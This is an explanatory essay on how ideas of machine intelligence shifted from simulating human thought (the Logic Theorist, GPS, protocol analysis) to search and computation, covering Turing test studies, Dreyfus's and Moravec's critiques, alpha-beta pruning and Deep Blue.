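# From simulating human thought to large-scale computation: how the idea of machine intelligence changed and what it means for AI safety

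## What are the two conceptions of machine intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and construction of machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess or holding a conversation. Researchers have worked with two ideas of what such a machine should be. One is a machine that works through a problem as a human does. The other is a machine that reaches good decisions by whatever method works, human or not.

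Chess shows the difference. A player in the middle of a game has about 35 legal moves. A master looks seriously at perhaps three of them, considers a few likely replies to each, and ignores the rest. A programmer can try to build a selective program that does the same. She asks masters what draws their attention to a move, such as an exposed king or an undefended piece, and has the program follow up only moves that involve such features. With three candidates at every turn, looking ahead two moves for each side means examining 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 lines of play.

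Another programmer writes an exhaustive program without consulting the masters. It generates every legal move, every reply, and so on. Two moves for each side now come to 35 × 35 × 35 × 35, or about 1.5 million lines. The program scores the position at the end of each line by a simple rule, such as counting the pieces, and plays the move that guarantees the best score, whatever the opponent replies. No person plays chess this way. Yet the two programs may well choose the same move, and an onlooker who sees only the move cannot tell which program made it.

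The selective program is also a theory of how chess masters think, so a bad move may mean that the theory is wrong. The exhaustive program offers no such theory, and its strength depends largely on the computer's speed, because looking one move further ahead for each side multiplies the work by 35 × 35, or 1,225.

### Some basic vocabulary

The exhaustive program relies on search, which means examining many possible sequences of actions and choosing by their outcomes. The selective program also searches, but very little. The score the exhaustive program assigns is its objective, the quantity that measures how good an outcome is. An objective is also called a "utility function" or "reward function". Decision quality means how good the expected outcomes of a system's actions are, measured by a given objective, so it depends on which objective is used. A program that only counts pieces will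 ruin its position to win a pawn, and this is a good decision by its own objective.

Neither chess program learns anything. When a program learns from data, its builders supply examples, such as the records of a million games, and a procedure that adjusts the program until it fits them, rather than writing the rule themselves. The program is now usually a neural network, a large formula made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a signal on to other units. To train the network, the computer runs it on an example, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a great many times. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large body of mostly human text.

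All of this requires arithmetic, which researchers measure in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A network unit with 1,000 inputs needs roughly 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, so it uses about 2,000 FLOP each time it runs. Researchers give the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second.

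### Four aims for the field

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig identify four aims of AI, which differ in whether they concern thought or action and in whether success is measured against people or an ideal standard.

| Aim | What counts as success | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking humanly | The program's steps match a person's | The General Problem Solver, whose makers compared its steps with those of people solving the same problems |
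| Acting humanly | The program's behaviour passes for a person's | A chatbot that people mistake for a human being |
| Thinking rationally | Every conclusion follows from the premises | A program that proves theorems by formal logic |
| Acting rationally | The action has the best expected outcome | Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat the world champion in 1997 |

The selective chess program belongs in the first row. It is an example of cognitive simulation, which means building a program whose steps match a human thinker's, so that the program serves as a theory of human thought. The exhaustive program belongs in the last row, with the rational agent, a system that picks the action with the best expected outcome, given its objective and what it knows.

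"Rational" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It depends only on the expected outcome of an agent's actions, so a rational agent can still lose through bad luck. A rational agent also does not have to reason. Someone who pulls a hand away from a hot stove acts before making any inference, and usually does better than someone who stops to deliberate. Acting rationally is therefore broader than thinking rationally, which depends only on correct inference.

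Russell and Norvig favour the rational agent. They argue that human behaviour is well adapted to one particular environment, whereas the standard of the best expected outcome has an exact mathematical definition that applies to any agent. They compare the choice to artificial flight, which succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped copying birds and studied aerodynamics. They concede that in any complicated environment, always finding the best action takes far more computation than a machine can do, so real systems only approximate the ideal.

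### Where the Turing test fits

The best-known proposal about machine intelligence belongs in the second row of the table, acting humanly. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as when the man played. In the usual modern form, called the Turing test, the interrogator questions one person and one machine and tries to identify the person.

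Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (the Manchester machine of his day had about 165,000) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the 70 per cent figure was a prediction, not a pass mark.

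Turing anticipated an objection to his test. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can in fact play the imitation game well. Passing the test would therefore count in a machine's favour, but failing it would show little, since a machine might fail because it is unlike us rather than because it is stupid. The exhaustive chess program is a small example, since it plays chess well but nobody who watched it work would mistake it for a person.

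Recent experiments confirm that how well a machine passes for human can have little to do with how well it makes decisions. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analyses 1,023 games, across all the systems tested, in which an interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side and then chose which was human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When it was given only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator, they chose it in 36 per cent. The longer instructions changed the model's manner but not its knowledge or reasoning ability. GPT-4o, another OpenAI language model, scored 21 per cent with the brief instruction, about the same as the 23 per cent scored by ELIZA, a simple rule-based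 chatbot from the 1960s.

The interrogators' questions support the same conclusion. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something any AI should know, so a model with extensive general knowledge has to withhold some of it to pass.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish, expecting a language model to do worse in a language with less training text. They had the model write its own instructions for the part, which were to aim at being credible as an ordinary person rather than seeming intelligent or helpful. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 remained undecided. In 23 assessments, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and they were right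 in only 2. With only 36 games, the study could have missed judges' ability to do moderately better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a participant can pass as a member of a particular social world, not intelligence in general, but they add that critics who dismiss this as surface mimicry underrate the competence fluent conversation takes.

Not everyone accepts that language models pass the Turing test. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed the 1950 instructions more closely and set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a human. Participants needed more than five minutes, and Temtsin suggests that short games explain the positive results elsewhere. This may be partly right, because short games make judging harder. *Who are you?* describes a very large online game with two-minute chats in which players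 facing a bot recognised it only 60 per cent of the time. But the Finnish games also had no time limit and ran for 30 to 100 minutes, although each judge asked only about five questions. The studies also used different models and instructions, so the time limit cannot fully explain the different results.

### Three things that "human-like" can mean

One of Turing's sample exchanges helps to separate the meanings. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After a pause of about thirty seconds, the answer given is 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721.

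The slowness and the mistake are human-like behaviour. A pocket calculator, which gives the right answer at once, lacks it.

A match between a program's behaviour and a person's supports the claim that the program follows human-like steps, but does not establish it. A person who adds column by column and forgets to carry the one into the hundreds gets the specimen answer. A program could reach the same wrong answer by that route, with both the carrying and the forgetting written into it. Another program could compute the correct sum instantly, subtract 100 and wait half a minute. The two programs look the same from outside on this question, so a researcher needs more evidence to tell them apart, such as the pattern of mistakes over many sums or a record of the intermediate results.

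In the remaining, physical sense, the machine has the same structure as the brain. Turing gave this little weight. People made much of the fact that computers and nervous systems both use electricity, but he called this a very superficial similarity. Charles Babbage had planned an entirely mechanical digital computer in the nineteenth century, and in principle any digital computer can do the work of any other if it has enough storage and time. Turing wrote that people looking for resemblances should look for "mathematical analogies of function".

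Structure may still matter in practice. In *Intelligence as Computation*, the roboticist Oliver Brock (2024) treats digital, analogue and mechanical devices as different ways of computing. He argues that they all have the same power in principle, but that a problem that is laborious for one can be easy for another. On that view, a brain-like design could make some abilities easier to build but would not make any new ones possible. Brock also wants researchers to study both intelligent behaviour and the mechanisms that produce it, and he calls this in some sense a return to the roots of the field.

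These kinds of likeness vary independently. The General Problem Solver was an attempt to reproduce the steps of human thinking on a computer that looked nothing like a brain. GPT-4.5 in its slangy persona behaved like a person for five minutes, but that does not show how it produced its sentences. An artificial neural network is based on an idea from nerve cells, usually runs on ordinary digital chips, and may behave in ways that no person would. Human-likeness properly means how closely a system's choices, errors or intermediate steps match those of people. It is distinct from how well the system performs and how much it resembles a brain. A claim that AI has become "less human" needs to specify which kind of likeness has declined.

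### The historical claim, and a reason to doubt it

According to a common account, the field moved from one conception of machine intelligence to the other. Early researchers tried to reproduce the steps of human thinking. Later researchers found that fast search, and then learning from large amounts of data, gave better results, and they came to define intelligence by the quality of a system's decisions. If this account is right, it matters to people who plan for advanced AI, because they have to decide whether knowledge of human minds is any guide to it.

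Both conceptions were there at the start. Turing raised the possibility of unhuman thinking in 1950, six years before the Dartmouth summer project that is usually treated as the beginning of the field. He also wanted to allow for a machine whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how it worked because they had developed it by experiment, which is a fair description of a trained neural network.

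*Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) traces a further division among the pioneers back to the start of the field. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who made the General Problem Solver, tried to reverse-engineer reasoning and problem-solving, while Warren McCulloch and Frank Rosenblatt studied what networks of connected nerve cells could compute. McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their model of a neuron in 1943, and fifteen years later Rosenblatt built a network of artificial neurons in custom-made hardware. This division was mainly between copying the steps of thought and copying the structure of the brain, so it does not match neatly the one between cognitive simulation and decision quality. It still complicates the common account, because today's computation-intensive systems descend largely from the work on networks of nerve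 cells, and those researchers also took a human being, or at least a human brain, as their model.

Holme and Tsvetkova found a similar overlap when they reviewed 75 years of AI in the social sciences. They could not arrange the work on a single timeline because several lines of research had started at different dates and were all still active. Early researchers also mixed the two conceptions in a single argument. Some reasoned that a program that performed a task well must be a good model of how people do it, and others argued the reverse.

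The claim that the field moved may mean that rational agents replaced cognitive simulation, which the early record makes doubtful. Or it may mean that the balance of effort and success shifted between two conceptions that had coexisted from the beginning. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but language models give some reason to doubt it too, since they get much of their ability by learning to continue what people have written.

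## How did the first programs simulate human thought?

In August 1955, four researchers proposed a two-month study of "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the study on the conjecture that any feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be ...". It did not specify whether the description had to be of how people think. In chess, for example, either a precise account of what masters notice or a procedure for examining every move would satisfy the conjecture.

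The Dartmouth proposal acknowledged that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". The bigger problem was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of existing machines. A program could simply try all possible answers in order, but the proposal dismissed this method as inefficient. If programs were the obstacle, researchers needed ideas for them, and people were an obvious source because they could already solve the problems.

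### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer J. C. Shaw, based their programs on how people solve problems. Their first program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs in elementary logic. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes a test in which they gave it the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and let it use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, about half of those in less than a minute each, on a computer that performed about 15,000 operations a second.

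The order of the theorems mattered a great deal. With the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds, because the proof took only one step. With only the axioms, it failed. When the researchers gave it the axioms and one helpful earlier theorem, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. Newell and colleagues pointed out that people also benefit from hints and from solving easier problems first. The work also grew quickly with the length of the proof, since the three-step proof took about ninety times as long as the one-step proof.

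Newell and colleagues wrote the Logic Theorist to prove theorems, not to model any particular person. They did not fit it to human data or take special care to match its elementary operations to human ones, but they still regarded it as evidence about human thought. They had believed from the start that a workable program would have to use many of the processes people use, and theirs worked. They estimated that the main alternative they had devised, an exhaustive search through possible proofs, would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

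The logician Hao Wang soon weakened this argument with a program that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a selective search. It used a systematic procedure from mathematical logic that takes a formula apart piece by piece. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus emphasized this result in a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute where Newell and Shaw had also worked. The comparison is not quite fair, because Wang's program ran on a faster computer and did not have to build its proofs from the axioms in *Principia*. But it showed that a program could succeed at this task without thinking like a person and without taking centuries.

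### The General Problem Solver and one student

Better evidence would have to come from the steps between the question and the answer. In *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought*, Newell and Simon (1961) compared the steps of their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), with those of an engineering student working on the same problem.

The student had to turn one expression into another. In words, the first was "(if R then not P) and (if not R then Q)", and the second was "not (not Q and P)". He saw only letters and symbols on a blackboard and did not know that they stood for logic. He had twelve rules for changing expressions and could ask the experimenter to apply any of them. The reader needs only six of the rules to follow what happened.

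| Rule | What it allows | Differences it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or" | Order of the letters |
| 2 | Turn "if A then B" into "if not B then not A" | Order, or whether a letter has a "not" |
| 6 | Turn "if A then B" into "not A or B", or back | Connecting word, or whether a letter has a "not" |
| 7 | Turn "(A or B) and (A or C)" into "A or (B and C)", or back | How often a letter appears, or grouping |
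| 8 | Keep one side of an "and" and drop the other | An unwanted letter |
| 12 | Combine "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C" | An unwanted letter |

The student talked aloud as he worked, and the experimenters recorded and transcribed what he said. Many psychologists distrusted introspection, in which people offer theories about their own minds. Newell and colleagues had argued in 1958 that thinking aloud is different because it is behaviour, just as circling an answer on a test is. A researcher can note that the student mentioned rule 8 before rule 6 without accepting his theories about how his mind works.

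GPS had three types of goal. It could try to transform one expression into another, to reduce a particular difference between two expressions, or to apply a rule (an "operator") to an expression. To transform an expression, it compared it with the target and picked out a difference. It then consulted a table that listed which operators affect which differences, much like the last column above. If the chosen operator did not fit the expression, GPS set itself a new goal of removing whatever stood in the way. Newell and Simon called this "means-ends analysis". The program printed a record of its goals, known as a trace, and on the student's problem it began like this:

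1. The first goal was to transform the starting expression into the target. The start contains R and the target does not, so the next goal was to remove R.
2. The table suggested rule 8. Keeping the left half gave "if R then not P", which has no Q, and the target needs Q. Keeping the right half lost P instead. GPS rejected both.
3. It turned to rule 7, which would merge the two appearances of R into one. Rule 7 needs an "or" in each half, and each half had an "if".
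4. It used rule 6 on the left half and then on the right, which gave "(not R or not P) and (R or Q)".
5. Rule 7 still did not fit, because only one R had a "not". GPS used rule 6 to change the other, but this brought back the "if" it had just removed.

The student took much the same route. He considered rule 8 first but gave it up because he would lose P or Q. He then looked for a way to get rid of the "ifs", found rule 6 and hoped to follow it with rule 7. He noticed that one R needed a "not", reached the same expression as GPS and said he was lost. Both reached the same dead end, apparently for the same reason, which is stronger evidence that they worked alike than two identical answers would have been.

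Newell and Simon also counted five exceptions to the program's account of the student's behaviour. The student considered the two halves of rule 8 together, whereas GPS tried them one after the other. He also asked for rule 6 on both halves at once. The most serious difference came when he needed the missing "not". GPS applied rule 6 to the expression it had, undoing its own work. The student went back and corrected himself, saying he should have used the rule on the left half only. Newell and Simon conceded that nothing in the program corresponded to this.

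The student later solved the problem. He used rule 8 to separate the two halves and rule 2 to turn the first into "if P then not R". He then used rule 12 to combine this with "if not R then Q" to get "if P then Q", and reached the target after a few more changes. The detailed comparison covered only the beginning of his attempt.

One student's work on one problem can show that a program of this kind can produce a recognisably human path, including a human failure, but not that people in general solve problems this way. Newell and Simon also used such transcripts to develop the program, so they had partly built in the fit. A fairer test would have been to finish the program first and then predict what a new student would do on a new problem.

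### Two aims in one program

Newell and Simon knew that others wanted to distinguish carefully between getting a machine to perform a task and simulating how people perform it. They wrote that GPS "maximally confuses the two approaches", and they thought both approaches benefited from the mixture. A human method might help a program that was stuck, and a program that ran proved that the psychological theory had no missing steps.

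In their 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman separated "Artificial Intelligence" from "Simulation of Cognitive Processes". They put the Logic Theorist in the first part and GPS in the second, although the same group had written both programs and GPS had grown out of the Logic Theorist. The division had some influence because AI had no textbook at the time and the collection became one by default, according to History of Information's *Feigenbaum & Feldman Issue "Computers and Thought," the First Anthology on Artificial Intelligence*.

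### Why cognitive simulation lost ground

In 1957, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Neither had happened by 1967. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, later dated AI's "Cognitive Simulation" phase to 1957–1962.

The exponential growth that had slowed the Logic Theorist was one reason. Even if good heuristics leave only three rules worth trying at each step, there are about 59,000 possible ten-step sequences and about 200 trillion thirty-step sequences. Newell and Simon (1964) acknowledged in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* that heuristics control this growth but don't eliminate it. They also noted that human players consider a hundred or so positions before a move, so a program that examines thousands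 almost certainly works differently.

The programs also depended on knowledge that people put in by hand. GPS used a general method, but its programmers had to supply the differences, the operators and the table connecting them for each new kind of problem. Choosing these well is a large part of solving a problem, so the programmers did much of the solving themselves. GPS handled small, well-defined tasks, such as logic exercises and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. In 1962 Newell reported that most of the problems of organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved.

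In psychology the approach lasted much longer. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) describes how Newell and Simon turned the comparison with the student into a regular method, now called protocol analysis. The researcher works out from the transcript how the subject represents the problem and which actions he considers. She then translates his remarks into a path through the states of the problem and looks for rules that would explain each choice. She writes those rules as a program and checks that it solves the problem by the same path.

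Newell and Simon's overall approach dominated research on problem solving until the early 1990s, when problem solving stopped driving work on complex thought. But their method of working out a person's strategy from a transcript did not become a standard research tool, and Ohlsson gives two main reasons. The method produced a detailed account of each person but no systematic way to combine the accounts, and the search for universal problem-solving strategies failed. He thinks one part of the theory has survived, the idea that people tackle unfamiliar problems by searching selectively among imagined actions. It still does not explain where people's representations and strategies come from.

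By then, Newell and others had turned to cognitive architectures in their search for general principles. These are programs meant to capture the parts of the mind that stay the same from task to task. Soar, which John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell developed in the 1980s, stores knowledge as if-then rules. When the rules do not determine what to do next, Soar sets up a subgoal, searches for an answer and stores the result as a new rule, so it does not have to search again in the same situation.

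ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, adds a memory in which facts fade. The basic strength of a fact is ln(t₁^–0.5 + t₂^–0.5 + …), where t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each use of the fact. In the simplest version, the time a person takes to recall a fact used once is proportional to √t. Recalling it after 100 seconds should therefore take five times as long as after 4 seconds, because √100 is 10 and √4 is 2. Psychologists can check such a prediction against the averages of many people, which was not possible with one student's transcript.

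### Dreyfus's objection

Dreyfus (1965) argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that cognitive simulation rested on a mistake. He claimed that people do not perform intelligent tasks by a series of simple, definite steps, so a program made of such steps is the wrong kind of theory of how they think.

He also attacked the evidence from GPS. He wrote that a law of falling bodies with five exceptions would not be a law, and that Newell and Simon had listed their exceptions without explaining them. That standard is too strict for a young science, and elsewhere they had claimed only "a rather good first approximation". His complaint about circular reasoning is harder to answer. When a trace contained steps the subject had not mentioned, the researchers could suppose that the subject had taken them unconsciously. That is reasonable if we already know that thought consists of such steps,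 but the traces were supposed to be the evidence for that.

Dreyfus also answered the argument that a computer can simulate any physical process, and therefore the brain. He accepted that it can in principle, but argued that a step-by-step simulation of the brain would not show that people think in steps. For example, a computer can solve equations one step at a time to calculate how a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, but nobody concludes from this that the liquid is solving equations.

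Newell and colleagues had already responded in 1958 to the standard warning that similar results do not imply similar processes. They argued that a fully specified mechanism that produces the behaviour is strong evidence for a theory, especially when no one can show that rival theories would produce it at all. This is a fair challenge to Dreyfus, who had no working alternative. But it gives a theory credit for being the only one available, and for logic problems Wang's program had already provided another.

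Dreyfus was partly right, as recognising patterns and using language proved hard to program with explicit rules. But neural networks later came to do both on ordinary digital computers, whereas he had held that significant progress in such areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, with the brain as the only prototype. His scorn for chess programs was undermined sooner, when one beat him in 1967.

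### Moravec and raw power

By the mid-1970s, some researchers doubted that the field most needed cleverer programs. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that computers were about a million times too weak and that this had distorted the whole field. In his view, researchers were working on ingenious shortcuts because their computers were too weak to run the obvious methods.

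Moravec based the figure on eyesight. The eye handles about ten images a second, and he estimated that the visual system performs about a thousand simple operations on each, such as detecting edges. That makes 10,000 operations a second on images of a million points. A PDP-10, a common research computer of the time, needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was about 1.6 million times slower than the visual system. Even after allowing for operations that a computer could skip, Moravec estimated that matching human vision would take 100,000 PDP-10s.

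Like Russell and Norvig, he compared AI with flight, but he drew a different lesson. He thought the difficulty had been a lack of power, since "with enough power anything will fly". Engineers with strong engines could build clumsy aeroplanes and then learn aerodynamics by improving them. This reversed the judgement in the Dartmouth proposal that programming was a bigger obstacle than machine capacity.

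John McCarthy, that proposal's first author, disagreed with Moravec in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He agreed that the shortest path to AI might well include a million-fold increase in computing power. But he still believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and he doubted that current ideas would suffice even with a billion times the power. He called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". As a test, he suggested that anyone with a brute-force method for vision could demonstrate it on one image without waiting for faster machines. By Moravec's own figures, a thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. A newer model of the PDP-10 would take about nine hours.

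## How did search defeat human-like play at chess?

Moravec and McCarthy could not settle their argument about raw computing power in 1976 because there was no agreed measure of progress in vision or language. Chess had such a measure, since every game produced a result, players had numerical ratings, and a program could play the same opponents each year on a faster machine.

Chess also had a reputation as a test of thought. In 1973 Simon and the psychologist William Chase called it "the intellectual game par excellence" and suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces a related comparison to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who called chess the drosophila of AI in 1965 when he had to justify spending expensive computer time on it.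 Geneticists study drosophila, a fruit fly, because it is simple and easy to keep, and because what they learn from it applies to other animals. Simon and Newell hoped to learn about human thought from chess in the same way, and in 1958 they wanted a program that made good moves for the right reasons.

The mathematician Claude Shannon had earlier made the case for working on chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He pointed out that the game has exact rules and a definite goal, and is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. He added that people generally believe skilful chess requires thinking, so if a machine played well, they would have to admit that machines can think or narrow their idea of thinking.

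### Shannon's two types of program

In principle, a machine could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ such lines, so a machine that checked a million a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A practical program has to stop early and estimate who is winning. Shannon suggested a formula that gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and scores the opponent the same way.

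Shannon's type A program, the exhaustive one from the start of this account, examines every line to a fixed depth and applies the formula there. Shannon expected it to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move at a million evaluations a second. The program would also stop partway through exchanges. If the last move it examined was White's queen taking Black's queen, it would count White a queen ahead, although Black was about to recapture.

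A type B program makes two changes. It follows checks, captures and threats until the position is quiet enough to evaluate, and it screens the moves at each step to skip pointless ones. Shannon took both ideas partly from strong players. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to analyse positions aloud, and in one experiment a master examined 16 lines of play and 44 positions.

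Ensmenger treats type B as an attempt to imitate people and type A as an attempt merely to get results. Shannon preferred type B, but he wrote that he was not suggesting a strategy designed "in our own image". He wanted one that suited a computer, which is fast and accurate but bad at recognising patterns, and he expected it to calculate far more than a person does. His type B program borrowed human methods where they saved time, but it was not a theory of how masters think, which is what Newell and Simon wanted their program to be.

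### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Both types choose between moves using a procedure called minimax. White wants the highest score and Black the lowest, so the program starts from the end positions and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, –7 and –6, so White should play the first move. One of the other moves might lead to a much better score for White, but only if Black makes a mistake.

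Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. The table below uses Shannon's three results and invented scores for the other end positions. The program works through the rows from top to bottom, and each row from left to right.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +6 | Worth +1 |
| B | –7 | skipped | skipped | Worth –7 at most |
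| C | +3 | –6 | skipped | Worth –6 at most |

The program has to score all three replies to A to find that A is worth +1. It can reject B after one reply, because that reply holds White to –7 and A is already better. After the first reply to C, C could still be better than A, but the second reply rules that out. The program has scored six positions instead of nine. It would have scored only five if it had looked at C's replies in a better order, but all nine if it had taken B first, then C, then A.

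Alpha-beta's advantage over a full search grows quickly with depth. Programmers measure depth in plies, which are single moves by one side. With b legal moves in every position, a search of d plies has bᵈ end positions. If d is even and the program always happens to examine the best move first, alpha-beta needs to examine only 2 × b^(d/2) – 1 of them. One good reply is enough to rule out a bad move, so at every second ply the program can often follow a single branch and ignore the rest.

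Estimates of the average number of legal moves in a chess position run from about 30 to 40, and Ensmenger uses 38. With 38 moves per position, a six-ply search reaches 38⁶, or about 3.0 billion, final positions, which perfect pruning reduces to about 110,000. At 200 million positions a second, the full search takes 15 seconds and the pruned search about half a millisecond. At twelve plies, the full search takes more than 1,400 years and the pruned search half a minute. Without pruning, even the fastest chess machine would therefore have been useless at that depth.

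No program orders the moves perfectly, since one that could always identify the best move would not have to search. But even a crude ordering, such as trying captures first, avoids much of the search.

Alpha-beta pruning is much safer than Shannon's type B screening because it drops a move only after proving that the move cannot affect the choice. A type B program may reject a winning sacrifice because it looks like a poor move. Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wanted a program to think like a chess player, helped to invent the technique that made this unnecessary, and added it to their own chess program in 1958. McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno each invented it independently, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

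### The turn to full-width search

Early programmers mostly favoured selection. Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* dates the change to the 1970s, when faster machines and more efficient search made type A programs stronger than selective ones. The best-known were the Chess 4.x series by David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University, which used full-width search, the type A approach with alpha-beta pruning. Chess 4.0 was the North American computer champion of 1973, and Chess 4.6 won the world computer championship in 1977 on a faster machine.

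Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs with custom chess hardware, beat the program Chaos convincingly in a play-off for the 1980 world title. In a 1990 history of computer chess, published in a book with a preface by Thompson, Tony Marsland called the win perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. He added that AI researchers had not readily accepted this idea.

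Another program, Blitz, began as a selective searcher that discarded some moves in every position. The time this saved was often not worth the risk, because screening mistakes accumulate. A screen that keeps the right move 99 times out of 100 will still discard a right move in about one in ten lines that are ten plies long. When Blitz's programmers gained access to a Cray supercomputer, they switched to searching every move but kept much of the program's chess knowledge. Renamed Cray Blitz, it won the 1983 world computer chess championship.

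Ensmenger writes that programmers had effectively abandoned all other approaches by the end of the 1960s, and elsewhere that they did so after Chess 4.0 won in the early 1970s. Both dates look too early, since selective programs lost ground over more than a decade of competition. Blitz was still selective when it started out, and Awit, a selective program from the University of Alberta, tied for second place in 1983.

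The machines that led to Deep Blue show how fast the hardware improved.

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2 to 6 | 700,000 to 2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14 to 24 | 4 to 7 million |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50 to 100 million |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100 to 200 million |

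Speed rose by up to 4,000 times in eleven years, but search depth grew far more slowly. Even with perfect move ordering, searching two plies further takes 38 times as much work, so a machine that is 4,000 times faster can search only four or five plies further. Ensmenger's claim that the performance of minimax programs scaled linearly with the hardware therefore can't be true of search depth, though the few extra plies did make the programs much stronger.

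Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, called speed apparently necessary in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, but he doubted that it would be enough. Deep Thought had played at grandmaster strength in tournaments, but a match against one opponent is harder for a machine because a grandmaster learns from the machine's mistakes and aims for positions it handles badly. Hsu therefore wanted the chip to include every evaluation rule from the chess books, along with new rules for every known weakness of computers.

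### What Deep Blue did

IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won the first game but lost the match 4–2. In May 1997 an improved version won the rematch 3.5–2.5.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) gives the most detailed account of the machine that won. Its 30 ordinary processors controlled 480 chess chips. The machine examined close to 200 million positions a second when play was quiet and about 100 million when it was sharp, and it averaged 126 million across the longer searches of the match. (Ensmenger uses a figure of one million in one calculation but gives 200 million elsewhere.) At the average speed, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, whereas de Groot's master had looked at 44.

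Deep Blue's designers rejected a uniform search, although numbers like these created the legend that the machine won by brute force alone. They had it examine every sequence of moves to a reasonable depth, about twelve plies in three minutes, to guard against simple errors. Beyond that depth, they had it search some lines further than others. Deep Thought had once lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly calculated much further along the lines that mattered, and the team expected Kasparov to calculate as deeply.

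Their solution was a system of credits. A forced move, one much better than any alternative, earned credit for its line of play. A single forced move did not earn enough to extend the search, but once a run of threats and forced replies had built up more than two plies of credit, the program searched that line further. A line with 3.25 plies of credit, for example, got two extra plies. Some lines ran to about 40 plies, but these extensions typically made the search two plies shallower everywhere else.

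Deep Blue thus combined Shannon's two types. It did not skip a move just because it looked poor, as in type A, and it followed forcing lines until the position settled, as in type B. Human masters also calculate furthest in forcing lines.

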